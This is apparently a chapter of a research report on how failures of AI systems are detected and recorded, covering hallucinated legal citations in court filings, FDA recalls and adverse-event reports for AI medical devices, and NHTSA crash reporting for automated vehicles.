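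Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September, and the government published it on Friday 3 October. Fortune (2025) described the publication as quiet. The journalist enquired 49 days after the date of the original report, and the public correction came 42 days after the enquiry, though newspaper readers knew about the errors by the start of September. A department spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, roughly 22% of the contract's value of about A$440,000.

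The official correction is less informative than the letters. Deloitte's list of changes for the department showed that some references were wrong, but mentioned generative AI only as the approved tool for the technical work. An analyst who relied on that list would miss Deloitte's admission to Finance that AI had probably caused the citation errors. Deloitte also maintained that its findings and recommendations still stood. The client accepted that the substance of the report was unchanged, and no opposing party had a reason to test that claim.

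### How a court finds an invented case

One of Deloitte's errors was an invented quotation from a Federal Court of Australia judgment. If a lawyer had put the quotation in a court filing, the other side would have had good reason to check it.

Lawyers in the US identify a case by its name and its place in a printed series. In "995 F.2d 348", 995 is the volume, F.2d the series and 348 the first page. The person who checks a filing looks up these numbers in a legal database. If no such page exists, the case may be an invention. If the page exists, the checker compares the names. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348, where a reader will actually find *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

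The next step is to search the real decision for any words that the filing quotes. Finally, the checker has to read the decision to see whether it supports the argument, and find out whether a later court has overturned it. The first two checks take minutes and cost nothing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares citations with the more than 18 million in its collection. The tool can't determine whether a case supports the point, so a lawyer still has to do that check, which is the slowest. Some decisions are available only in paid databases, so a failed search in a free one doesn't prove that a case is fake.

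If the filer has not done this work, it falls to the opposing lawyers, the judge's clerks or the judge. Opposing lawyers have an obvious motive to do it, and more courts are also criticising those who fail to notice the other side's invented cases, according to an *ABA Journal* article quoted in Currier (2026).

A court that suspects that a filing contains invented material will often order the filer to explain it. The outcome ranges from a warning to losing the case or being suspended from practice. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his request. A false citation doesn't necessarily make the underlying argument wrong.

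Courts punish concealment more heavily than the original error. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, compared several orders and found that judges repeatedly tied the penalty to how the lawyer behaved after the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the filer deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them, which the judge called a cover-up. A newspaper that silently deletes errors in the same way usually faces no penalty.

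### The court database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has collected these decisions since April 2025. His database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The earliest cases are from 2023, the year of *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem widely known.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes cases in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material invented by generative AI. An accusation from the other side or a passing remark by the judge is not enough. Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and calls this a judgement call. The database excludes fake citations with no link to AI.

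The total counts decisions, so the number of invented citations is higher. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* discusses a New York appeal in which the papers contained 23 fake citations, many of which the lawyer filed after learning of the problem. The court fined him $5,000 for them. The decision in that appeal would count once in the total, as would a decision about a single false quotation.

Two collections are detailed enough to show who filed the faulty papers. Vaquill counted the US entries in Charlotin's file on 12 October 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British collection, which reached 100 entries that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

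| Collection | Entries | People representing themselves | Lawyers | Other, mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, US only | 1,492 | 885 (59%) | 587 (39%) | About 20 |
| Lee, UK | 100 | 64 | 18 | 18 |

These figures can't show that people without lawyers make more errors per filing, and Lee gives the same warning about his own collection. To show that, we would need to know how many AI-assisted filings each group made, and nobody has those numbers. People who represent themselves often lack access to paid legal databases and may not know that chatbots invent cases. Their errors may also be easier to catch if the opposing lawyer has access to those databases.

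The larger gap for oversight is that nobody can sort the entries by who first noticed the error. Vaquill's description of the file includes fields for the court, the type of party, the AI tool, the outcome and the penalty, but not for this. A researcher might recover some of the information by reading the decisions one at a time. Until then, the idea that opposing parties catch most invented cases is plausible but untested.

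The database is also a poor guide to which AI products fail. Of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is the most common name among the rest, but that may only reflect how many people use it. About 30 to 40 entries name products made for lawyers.

Small changes in record-keeping can distort counts of such cases. The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis attach a notice to decisions that mention invented citations, so that readers don't mistake the citations for real ones. A librarian at the University of North Carolina had set up an automatic alert to track these decisions, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the alert stopped working when the wording of the notice changed. A count based on that alert would have dropped to zero even though courts were still issuing the decisions.

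### Orders that judges withdrew

Judges have also published rulings containing AI errors. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. Lawyers in both cases had pointed out serious errors, including quotations that did not appear in the cited sources.

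Neither judge said at the time that AI was involved. Both did so in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley asked about it. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

The lawyers found the errors within days or weeks, but attributing them to AI took about three months longer and needed pressure from outside the courts. A judge can order a lawyer to explain a fake citation, but lawyers can't order a judge to explain one, and they may hesitate to embarrass the person who will decide their case. Demir (2026) notes in *Commit or Abstain?* that Charlotin's database now includes judges' orders among its cases.

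### Whether the rise in court cases means that AI is getting worse

Fortune (2026) reported in May 2026 that cases like those in the database had risen from two or three a month to around five a day in about a year. The evidence suggests that most of this rise has causes other than AI systems inventing more than they used to.

Liu and colleagues ran the test of free ChatGPT models on legal drafting mentioned in the previous section. The oldest models, which people used in 2023, invented around 25% of their citations, compared with 1.23% for the best model of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rate has risen since mid-2024, but GPT-5.1's rate was still just over a quarter of that of the 2023 models.

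Over the same period, Vaquill's count of US cases that involve lawyers grew about 52-fold, from 4 in 2023 to 207 in 2025. By the first section's formula, if the failure rate fell by a factor of 3.8, exposure and reporting together must have grown about 200-fold (52 × 3.8). This estimate is rough because four cases are a small base, lawyers also use tools other than ChatGPT, and newer models put more citations in each document. But even if it is far off, something other than a higher rate of invention must explain most of the growth.

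Wider use of AI is one explanation for the rise. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students on summer jobs at firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is far too small to explain the rise by itself. But the survey doesn't measure how much each person uses AI, and someone who tried it once in 2025 may draft every document with it in 2026. Nobody has counted how many filings are prepared with AI.

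More checking also raises the count in Charlotin's database. Lawyers and judges who have read about invented cases are more likely to look for them, and free tools make the search easier. Charlotin began the database in April 2025 and had to find earlier cases after the fact, so it probably misses more of them than later ones. MPR News (2025) reported that he had 206 cases by July 2025. After that, media coverage and referrals from readers helped him find new ones.

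The number of new cases has since stopped rising. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. That is about five a day in the first quarter, which matches Fortune's figure, and about four a day in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 cases by 23 November. The running total rises with every new case, which may be why some writers still describe the problem as growing.

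Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He may be right, but a falling count measures AI quality no better than a rising one does. Some recent decisions have probably not reached him yet. In the spring he told Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that the total had levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, but the counts for the first two quarters are now both well above that. Judges may also be tiring of the subject. If a judge deals with a fake citation in one sentence, where a year earlier they would have written three pages, the database's rules exclude the case.

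The type of error may also be changing. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted in October 2026, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. A federal appeals court had observed in February that the problem is now often false quotations or misstatements of law, according to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026). These errors are harder to find because the cited case exists.

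Demir's experiment suggests one way these errors arise. He showed six language models a passage from a court opinion and a list of possible holdings (a holding is the legal point that a case decided). In 1,670 questions, every listed holding was wrong and the correct answer was "none of these". The models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. He tested mostly small, cheap models at low reasoning settings, so the strongest systems may do better. If a chatbot that can search real cases behaves the same way, it will replace invented citations with real but irrelevant ones, and the number of errors that courts detect could fall faster than the total number of errors.

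Automatic checking has not yet solved this problem. Liu and colleagues tested a GPT-5 system with access to legal databases, and it caught 84.4% of the false citations in their test set. Its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms, so a clerk using it would still have to check each warning by hand.

An unknown number of invented citations never reach a court decision. The parties may settle before anyone checks, or the judge may ignore a weak argument without looking up its sources. Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" than he had found. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) says that, even counting undetected cases, the total is probably small compared with the volume of US litigation. Charlotin also told Robert that he did not think there were that many cases, all things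 considered.

A random sample of court filings would give a better answer than any of these counts. Researchers could check every citation in the sample, as Topaz and colleagues did for biomedical papers, and repeat this each year. Such a study is feasible for the US federal courts, which keep their filings in one electronic system. But most American cases are in state courts, and Hicks points out that their records are not collected centrally.

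## Recalls and adverse event reports for medical devices

Makers of medical devices face stricter reporting rules than publishers or newspapers. In the US they must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and many malfunctions, and about repairs that reduce a risk to health. The FDA makes most of this information public. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports more than 1,600 authorised AI devices in September 2026, with radiology the largest field. The public records cover sudden faults fairly well, such as software that brings up the wrong patient's scan, but they mostly miss AI tools that gradually become less accurate.

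### From an adverse event to a closed recall

An adverse event report may begin when a patient or nurse tells the manufacturer that something went wrong. The manufacturer must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that its device may have caused, normally within 30 days. It must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

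The FDA removes confidential details and publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). It receives 2 to 4 million reports a year, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. The company that files a report may deny that its device caused the event, so a report is not an admission of fault.

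A recall is a separate process, and it can begin without any adverse event report. It usually goes as follows:

1. The manufacturer or the FDA identifies a defect.
2. The manufacturer decides to remove or correct the device. If it does so to reduce a risk to health, it must tell the FDA within 10 working days.
3. The manufacturer notifies hospitals and other owners, then retrieves or repairs the devices.
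4. The FDA assesses the danger and puts the recall in one of three classes.
5. The manufacturer finishes the work and asks the FDA to close the recall.
6. The FDA closes it once satisfied that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts.

| Recall class | Danger from using the device | Recalls begun in fiscal years 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | Serious harm or death is reasonably probable | 350 (9%) |
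| Class II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | 3,468 (88%) |
| Class III | Harm is unlikely | 116 (3%) |

Closing a recall, the last step, can take years. Among the Class I recalls the FDA had closed, the median time from start to closure was 610 working days, or nearly two and a half years. The agency aims to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing its work, but GAO found that it took longer in 74% of cases. FDA officials said they lacked staff and gave priority to the early stages of the most dangerous recalls. The closing date is therefore a poor estimate of when the problem was fixed, because a device may have been safe for a year or more while its recall was still open.

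### Who identifies the defect

Manufacturers identified the problem in 3,788 of the 3,934 recalls that GAO examined (96%), and the FDA did so in 145 (4%). In the remaining case, the manufacturer acted at the FDA's formal request. The FDA can also order a recall but has not done so since 1992.

These figures do not show who alerted the manufacturer. A recall counts as manufacturer-identified whether the company found the fault in its own tests or learned of it from a surgeon's complaint. Hospitals and patients may have detected many of the faults, so an overseer cannot conclude from the 96% that companies' internal monitoring works well.

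The label can also give the FDA too much credit. In 2023 an FDA inspector found that a company's warming blankets had overheated and burned patients. The law required the company to report the burns, but it had not done so and had no proper procedure for reporting them. GAO uses this case as an example of the FDA identifying a problem, although the burned patients had presumably noticed it before the inspector did. The recall began in December 2024, nine months after the FDA sent the company a warning letter.

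In another of GAO's examples, FDA staff noticed a pattern in adverse event reports about a silicone breathing tube and warned hospitals by letter in 2022. The manufacturer issued a safety notice two days later. It eventually disclosed 77 complaints, the earliest from March 2020, so users had probably been reporting the problem for about two years before the FDA's letter.

MAUDE, FDA's database of adverse event reports for medical devices, contains some of the information needed to identify who found a problem. Its fields include how the manufacturer learned of the event and, where relevant, the recall number, according to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. But many recalls of AI devices have no matching report. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for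 adverse event reports on 40 recalled AI devices and found none for 26. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched both adverse event reports and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing for 22 of 43 recalled devices.

Some of these manufacturers may have found the fault before it led to a reportable event. Others may have received complaints and not passed them on. Ren and colleagues may also have missed some reports, because they had to search by device and manufacturer names, which people can enter in different ways.

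### Why the recall totals differ

Four studies that cover much the same set of AI devices arrived at different totals.

| Study | AI devices covered | Devices recalled | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, cleared by July 2023 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878, cleared by March 2024 | Not given | 162 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903, authorised by August 2024 | 43 (4.8%) | Not given |
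| Lee and colleagues | 950, on the FDA's list in November 2024 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |

The difference arises partly because the studies used different versions of the FDA's list and searched for recalls at different times. They also had different rules for inclusion. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025), Chen, Teng and colleagues left out devices that had not gone through 510(k) clearance, the usual route to market, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Ren and colleagues took their 43 recalled devices from an earlier study, Windecker, Baj and colleagues' *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), so neither of these two studies independently confirms the other's count.

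How recall events are counted probably matters more. The FDA can issue several recall numbers for one fault, and one recall number can cover several devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counts every pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single fault in three models of scanner adds at least three events. Lin and colleagues' list appears to include an example, in which two devices have the same recall reason, a lubricating grease that causes dots or lines on images of the head.

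A few devices also account for a large share of the recalls. One device in the same list had 27, for reasons including software that underestimated the treatment dose. Lin and colleagues give the total number of recalls as 113 in their results and 111 in their discussion, but the entries in their list add up to 112. The number of recalled devices is a more stable measure than the number of recalls, but it treats a device with 27 recalls the same as a device with one.

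The totals include recalls of devices that contain AI even when the fault had nothing to do with the AI, as with the grease, a probe handle that could crack and a battery that ran down too soon. In Ren and colleagues' sample, 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2.1% (14 of 664) of those that consisted only of software. The 2.1% is the better guide to how often AI software leads to a recall, though it still includes devices recalled for ordinary programming errors.

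The recorded cause of a recall gives only limited evidence of whether an AI model was at fault. Chen and colleagues found that software-related causes accounted for 46% of recalls of AI devices, compared with 9% for all other devices cleared through 510(k). But the FDA's list of causes has no category for a badly trained model, so such a fault would probably be recorded as "software design", as would a bug in a menu. In 23% of the AI recalls, the manufacturer was still investigating the cause. Manufacturers also supply most of the analysis behind the recorded causes, and the FDA checks that it makes sense.

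### What the time from clearance to recall measures

Recalls of AI devices often happen soon after authorisation. Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the 182 recall events (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. In Ren and colleagues' sample, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.

The time from a device's clearance to its recall can be much longer than the detection delay, which is the time between a fault's first appearance and its discovery. Suppose the FDA clears a scan-reading tool in January 2023 and the first hospital installs it in September. In March 2024 the manufacturer sends out an update with a bug that flips some images. The first flipped image appears in April, a radiographer notices the problem in May, and the manufacturer starts a recall in July. The time from clearance to recall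 is 18 months, most of it before the bug existed, but the detection delay is only one month.

Like the median time to retraction, this median is biased toward short times, because slower recalls had not happened yet. Lee and colleagues accounted for this by estimating the share of devices still free of recalls after a given time, using a method that allows for devices with a short history. The share was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. Recalls therefore cluster early even after allowing for the bias, with about 3.4% of devices having their first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

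The reason for the clustering is less clear. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) clearance process misses faults that appear soon after launch, since it does not require manufacturers to test devices on patients first. But manufacturers may also find faults sooner because they watch their first customers closely, so an early recall that points to inadequate testing may also reflect good monitoring.

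MAUDE could give better measures of delay, at least for individual events, because it has separate fields for when the event happened, when the manufacturer learned of it, and when the FDA received the report. The time between the first two would approximate the detection delay, but the event date is missing from about a third of the reports on AI devices.

### Software fixes outside the recall count

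A manufacturer can often correct AI software remotely without calling the correction a recall. Lee and colleagues note that they had to exclude such updates. The law requires a report only if the manufacturer makes the correction to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a violation that may create such a risk, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether either condition applies.

It can be difficult to judge whether an update to an AI tool is an improvement or a correction. Suppose a company retrains its model and the new version finds 91% of fractures in elderly patients, up from 84%. The company could describe this update as a routine improvement or as the correction of a weakness that had caused missed fractures. Only the second description would be likely to lead to a recall.

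Such fixes sometimes enter the record years later. Recall Atlas' *Automated Impella Controller recall (Abiomed, Nov 2026)* (2026), a page copied from FDA records, also lists a recall dated 30 September 2026 of the controller for Abiomed's heart pumps. It describes this recall as a "Retrospective report of issues remedied in 2019" through new firmware, the software built into the controller. The page does not present the controller as an AI device, but the same rules apply to AI software. A count of recalls by year would place the problem in 2026, seven years after Abiomed fixed it. The number of similar fixes that remain unreported is unknown.

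### Why listed companies have more recalls

Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53.2% of the AI devices that Lee and colleagues studied, but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events and 98.7% of the recalled units. Their devices had about ten times as many recall events per device as those of private companies. After adjusting for clinical testing, medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020, Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of any recall were 5.9 times as high for a listed company's device. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.4 to 14.6, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but chance is an unlikely explanation.

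Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may push listed companies to launch products too early, and call for more research. They have some evidence for this, since 96.9% of recalled devices from smaller listed companies lacked clinical validation (published evidence of tests on patient data), compared with 77.7% for established listed companies and 40% for private ones.

The other explanation is that listed companies are better at finding and reporting faults. They tend to be larger, with staff whose job is to handle complaints and deal with regulators. A start-up with five employees may fix a bug and never consider whether the fix was legally a recall. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, by Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), similarly raises the possibility that the devices with the most adverse event reports simply have the most diligent manufacturers.

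At least two other differences between listed and unlisted companies could produce the same result, even if listed companies' products were no worse and their reporting no better. Listed companies probably sell more copies of each device, so the same fault has more chances to appear. Large listed companies such as Siemens also sell scanners with AI built in, while many start-ups sell only software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for sales or for hardware, and hardware made a large difference in Ren and colleagues' data. Counting each device separately also inflates a company's share of recall events if it uses the same faulty part in a range of scanners, though it does not affect the odds of any recall.

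The available data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Comparing recalls per scan read would help, but companies would have to disclose how much hospitals use their devices. The FDA could also inspect a random sample of listed and private companies and count the faults that each had failed to report. If private companies had many more unreported faults, more diligent reporting by listed companies would explain much of the difference in recalls. Until then, a regulator that treats a high number of recalls as a sign of bad products might be punishing the companies that report properly.

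### Whether missing clinical evidence predicts recalls

Clinical evidence for AI devices is scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three that researchers had tested for effects on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. If devices with little evidence were recalled more often than better-tested ones, regulators would have a reason to demand more testing before release.

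Judging by simple percentages, devices without clinical validation seem more likely to be recalled. In Ren and colleagues' sample, 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study had a recall, compared with 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information. Lee and colleagues, who defined clinical validation differently, estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high without it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

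Ren and colleagues then used a statistical model to adjust for other differences between devices, such as whether they included hardware. The hazard ratio for devices with missing information was 1.39, meaning that at any given time after authorisation, such a device was about 39% more likely to be recalled than a similar device with a clinical study. But the 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 16% lower recall risk to one three and a half times as high, including no difference.

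Ren and colleagues still counted missing information as a risk factor because their threshold was an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, which allows up to a one-in-five chance that the true ratio is 1 or lower. That threshold may be reasonable for deciding what to investigate next, but meeting it does not establish that missing information is a risk factor. With only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 candidate factors, no model could have produced a precise answer.

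The model also included whether a device appeared in the adverse event reports or European safety notices. A safety notice announces a corrective action by the manufacturer, so it may be another record of the same fault that led to the US recall. The strong link that Ren and colleagues found between European notices and US recalls therefore does not show that the notices gave an early warning.

### What the adverse event reports contain

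Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports for medical devices, for reports from 2010 to 2023 on a list of 823 AI devices and found 943. This is a tiny share of the millions of device reports the FDA receives every year. It could mean that AI devices rarely cause harm or that people rarely report it when they do.

Two products account for 63% of the 943 reports: a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose monitor from DarioHealth (275). An analyst who used these reports to find the most common type of AI failure would mostly learn about misidentified bacteria and incorrect blood sugar readings. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI, but their breakdown by product code, the FDA's label for a type of device, suggests a lower figure.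 The four codes with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%, and no four devices could account for more than that.

The reports also lack basic information, and more often than those on other devices.

| Information | Missing from AI device reports | Missing from all device reports |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event took place | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
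| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing location matters particularly for AI because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. An analyst could not tell from this field whether several reports came from the same clinic.

Even complete reports can be misleading. Two of the 943 are classified as deaths, both of people who used the Dario monitor, but nothing in either report indicates that the device was involved. A heart analysis by the company HeartFlow wrongly showed no problem, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. That report is classified as an injury, although HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to a human analyst, not the software. By contrast, a patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both were of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

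The FDA warns against using MAUDE to calculate how often events occur or to compare devices, citing under-reporting, inaccurate and unverified reports, and a lack of data on how much people use each device. Analysts can look for problems that make up an unusually large share of one device's reports, but this does not give a failure rate.

In 2019 the FDA closed a programme that had let companies file some adverse event reports in summary form, out of public view. It then released millions of reports from the previous 20 years, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*. Earlier counts of public reports in the database would have missed them.

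The FDA is due to replace MAUDE. In March 2026 it launched a single system for adverse events from all its products that publishes reports in real time, and said that device reports would move there in May. *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in August. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that companies' reporting duties stay the same but that the FDA is dropping some event codes. If a type of problem seems to disappear in 2026, analysts should first check whether the FDA has dropped its code.

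### Why a gradual loss of accuracy goes unreported

AI tools can become less accurate without any change to their software. One cause is covariate shift, which can happen when a hospital starts to use a tool on patients who are older, or from a different ethnic group, than those in its training data. Another is concept drift, where the relationship between the patients' data and the disease changes, for example because a new treatment alters what a typical scan looks like. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's system cannot record either problem, because neither is an adverse event.

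Suppose a tool finds 90 of every 100 cancers in the population on which its manufacturer tested it, but only 75 of every 100 at a hospital with different patients. At that hospital it misses 25 cancers in every 100 instead of the expected 10. When a doctor discovers a missed cancer, nothing about that case shows whether it is one of the 10 expected misses or one of the 15 extra ones. The software did not crash or display an error, so neither the doctor nor the manufacturer has an obvious malfunction to report.

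The difference appears only in the totals, and a single hospital may need a long time to see it. If 1% of patients have cancer, 1,000 scans will include about 10 cases. The hospital should expect one miss at the original accuracy and two or three at the lower one. But even at the original accuracy, it would see two or more misses about a quarter of the time by chance. It also has to find out which patients had cancer, and some may get their diagnosis months later at another hospital.

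Errors are even harder to identify from individual reports when a tool predicts probabilities. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the tool has not necessarily made a mistake, since one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that assigns an 80% probability of disease to each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. The tool is clearly wrong about the group, but no report about a single patient could show this.

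Some failures go unreported because people work around them. Doctors who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it, and Babic and colleagues point out that nobody then has a reason to tell the FDA. The reporting codes do not encourage reporting either. In recent device reports on openFDA, the agency's public data service, the most common problem code was for implants that failed to bond with the bone. In 15,295 cases, the reporter used a code meaning that no appropriate term was available.

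Finding a gradual loss of accuracy requires comparing a tool's output with what later happened to many patients. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers check whether similar patients get similar results, and report every three months on changes to their training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use their devices. Manufacturers would need hospitals' help because hospitals hold the diagnoses.

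In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comments on how to monitor devices based on generative AI after release (FDA, 2026). In November the patient-safety organisation ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). It was still looking for hospitals to help design the method. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, advised hospitals to decide, when they buy a device, how they would detect a failure and who could take the device offline.

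## Recalls and crash reports for automated vehicles

In the US, companies must report certain automated vehicle crashes to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, under its Standing General Order, and a manufacturer must file a recall when it decides that its vehicles have a safety defect. Crash reports miss any failure that ends without a collision, such as a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus. Recalls can cover those failures, but a recall is weak evidence that the company has fixed them. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company installed new software to prevent it.

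### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in 2021, when it was getting little timely information about crashes and the quality of that information varied between manufacturers. The order applies only to the companies it names and covers two types of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving within set limits, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to watch the road constantly. With either type, a crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it, so a driver taking over just before impact doesn't exempt the company from reporting.

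NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* sets out the other conditions, which are stricter for automated driving systems.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital or an inflated air bag | Report | Report |
| A collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report | Report |
| A vehicle that needs towing, but none of the above | Report | No report |
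| Property damage above a threshold, but none of the above | Report | No report |

Reports on the most severe crashes are due within five days, and reports on less severe ones are due monthly. The time is counted from when the company receives notice of the crash. A robotaxi operator may learn of a crash almost immediately from the car's own data. A carmaker whose customers own the cars may not learn of one unless someone complains. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good data links may therefore report more crashes than one with poor links, even if its cars are no worse.

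The reporting system worked quickly in January 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school. She had minor injuries, according to Education Week (2026). NHTSA (2026) recorded that Waymo told the agency the same day, 23 January, and filed the required report on 28 January. The agency then opened an inquiry based on that report.

The published reports have gaps that limit their use. NHTSA gives the month of each crash but not the day. Companies can ask it to withhold the written description of the crash, which is often the best evidence of whether the software or another driver was at fault. They don't have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. (California collects its own collision reports, which researchers have used to test a news-based incident database.)

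### How the June 2025 amendment broke the series

NHTSA changed its crash-reporting order effective 16 June 2025. It set a damage threshold for reporting minor crashes of automated driving systems, so some of these crashes no longer enter the record. It also relaxed the deadlines, which had required companies to report some crashes within one day. The order no longer requires two companies to report the same crash unless they have different information about it.

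Each change can lower the number of reports without any change in safety. Suppose robotaxis had 50 crashes in May 2025 and 50 in July, and ten in each month caused only slight damage. Suppose also that two companies both reported five of the other May crashes. There would then be 55 or more reports for May and only 40 for July. An analyst could remove the duplicates from the May figure, since NHTSA marks reports that seem to concern the same crash. Removing the slight crashes is harder, because the analyst would have to estimate the damage from what the company wrote at the time.

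The amendment also made it harder to interpret the absence of a report. Companies used to file a report every month, even if they had nothing new to report. They now file a monthly report only if they had a reportable crash, so a month without a report could mean that the company had no reportable crashes or that it failed to report them.

NHTSA keeps the data from before and after the rule change in separate files. Its charts used to sort crashes by the type of system fitted to the vehicle, and now sort them by the type in use before the crash. NHTSA is still correcting reports in which companies confused the two types. A chart that joins the two periods without adjustment would probably show a fall in reported crashes in mid-2025, partly because of the new rules.

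### Tesla's late crash reports

Even a mandatory record depends on companies reporting on time. In 2025 NHTSA staff noticed that Tesla had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. The agency opened an audit query to investigate whether Tesla was meeting its reporting duties. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 10 October, lists more than 100 reports that may have been late.

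The letter also outlines Tesla's explanation as NHTSA understood it. Some of the company's data sources had not been identifying reportable crashes as intended, and after Tesla recognised this, it searched the older data for crashes it had missed. Faults in the cars' communication modules may also have delayed some of the information.

If that is right, it matters when a company "receives notice" of a crash. Tesla could argue that it had no notice until an employee found the crash in the old data, so a report filed within days of that discovery was on time. NHTSA could reply that Tesla had notice once the data reached its computers. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the date Tesla first had notice of each crash and, for any found in an internal data review, the date the first employee learned of it.

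These reports have a field for how the company learned of the crash, which few other public records of AI failures have. The entries that NHTSA asked Tesla to explain include an internal data review, a customer's privacy request, an employee who mentioned the crash in conversation, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. If the entries were reliable, an analyst could work out what share of crashes each company's own systems detect.

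NHTSA also asked Tesla why it had not reported a crash that killed four people. NHTSA knew about the crash from an article in *The Independent*, so it still seems to need the press to check whether a mandatory record is complete. Tesla may have had a good reason for not reporting the crash, such as evidence that no automated system was in use. It had until 21 November 2025 to reply, and could face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it did not respond fully.

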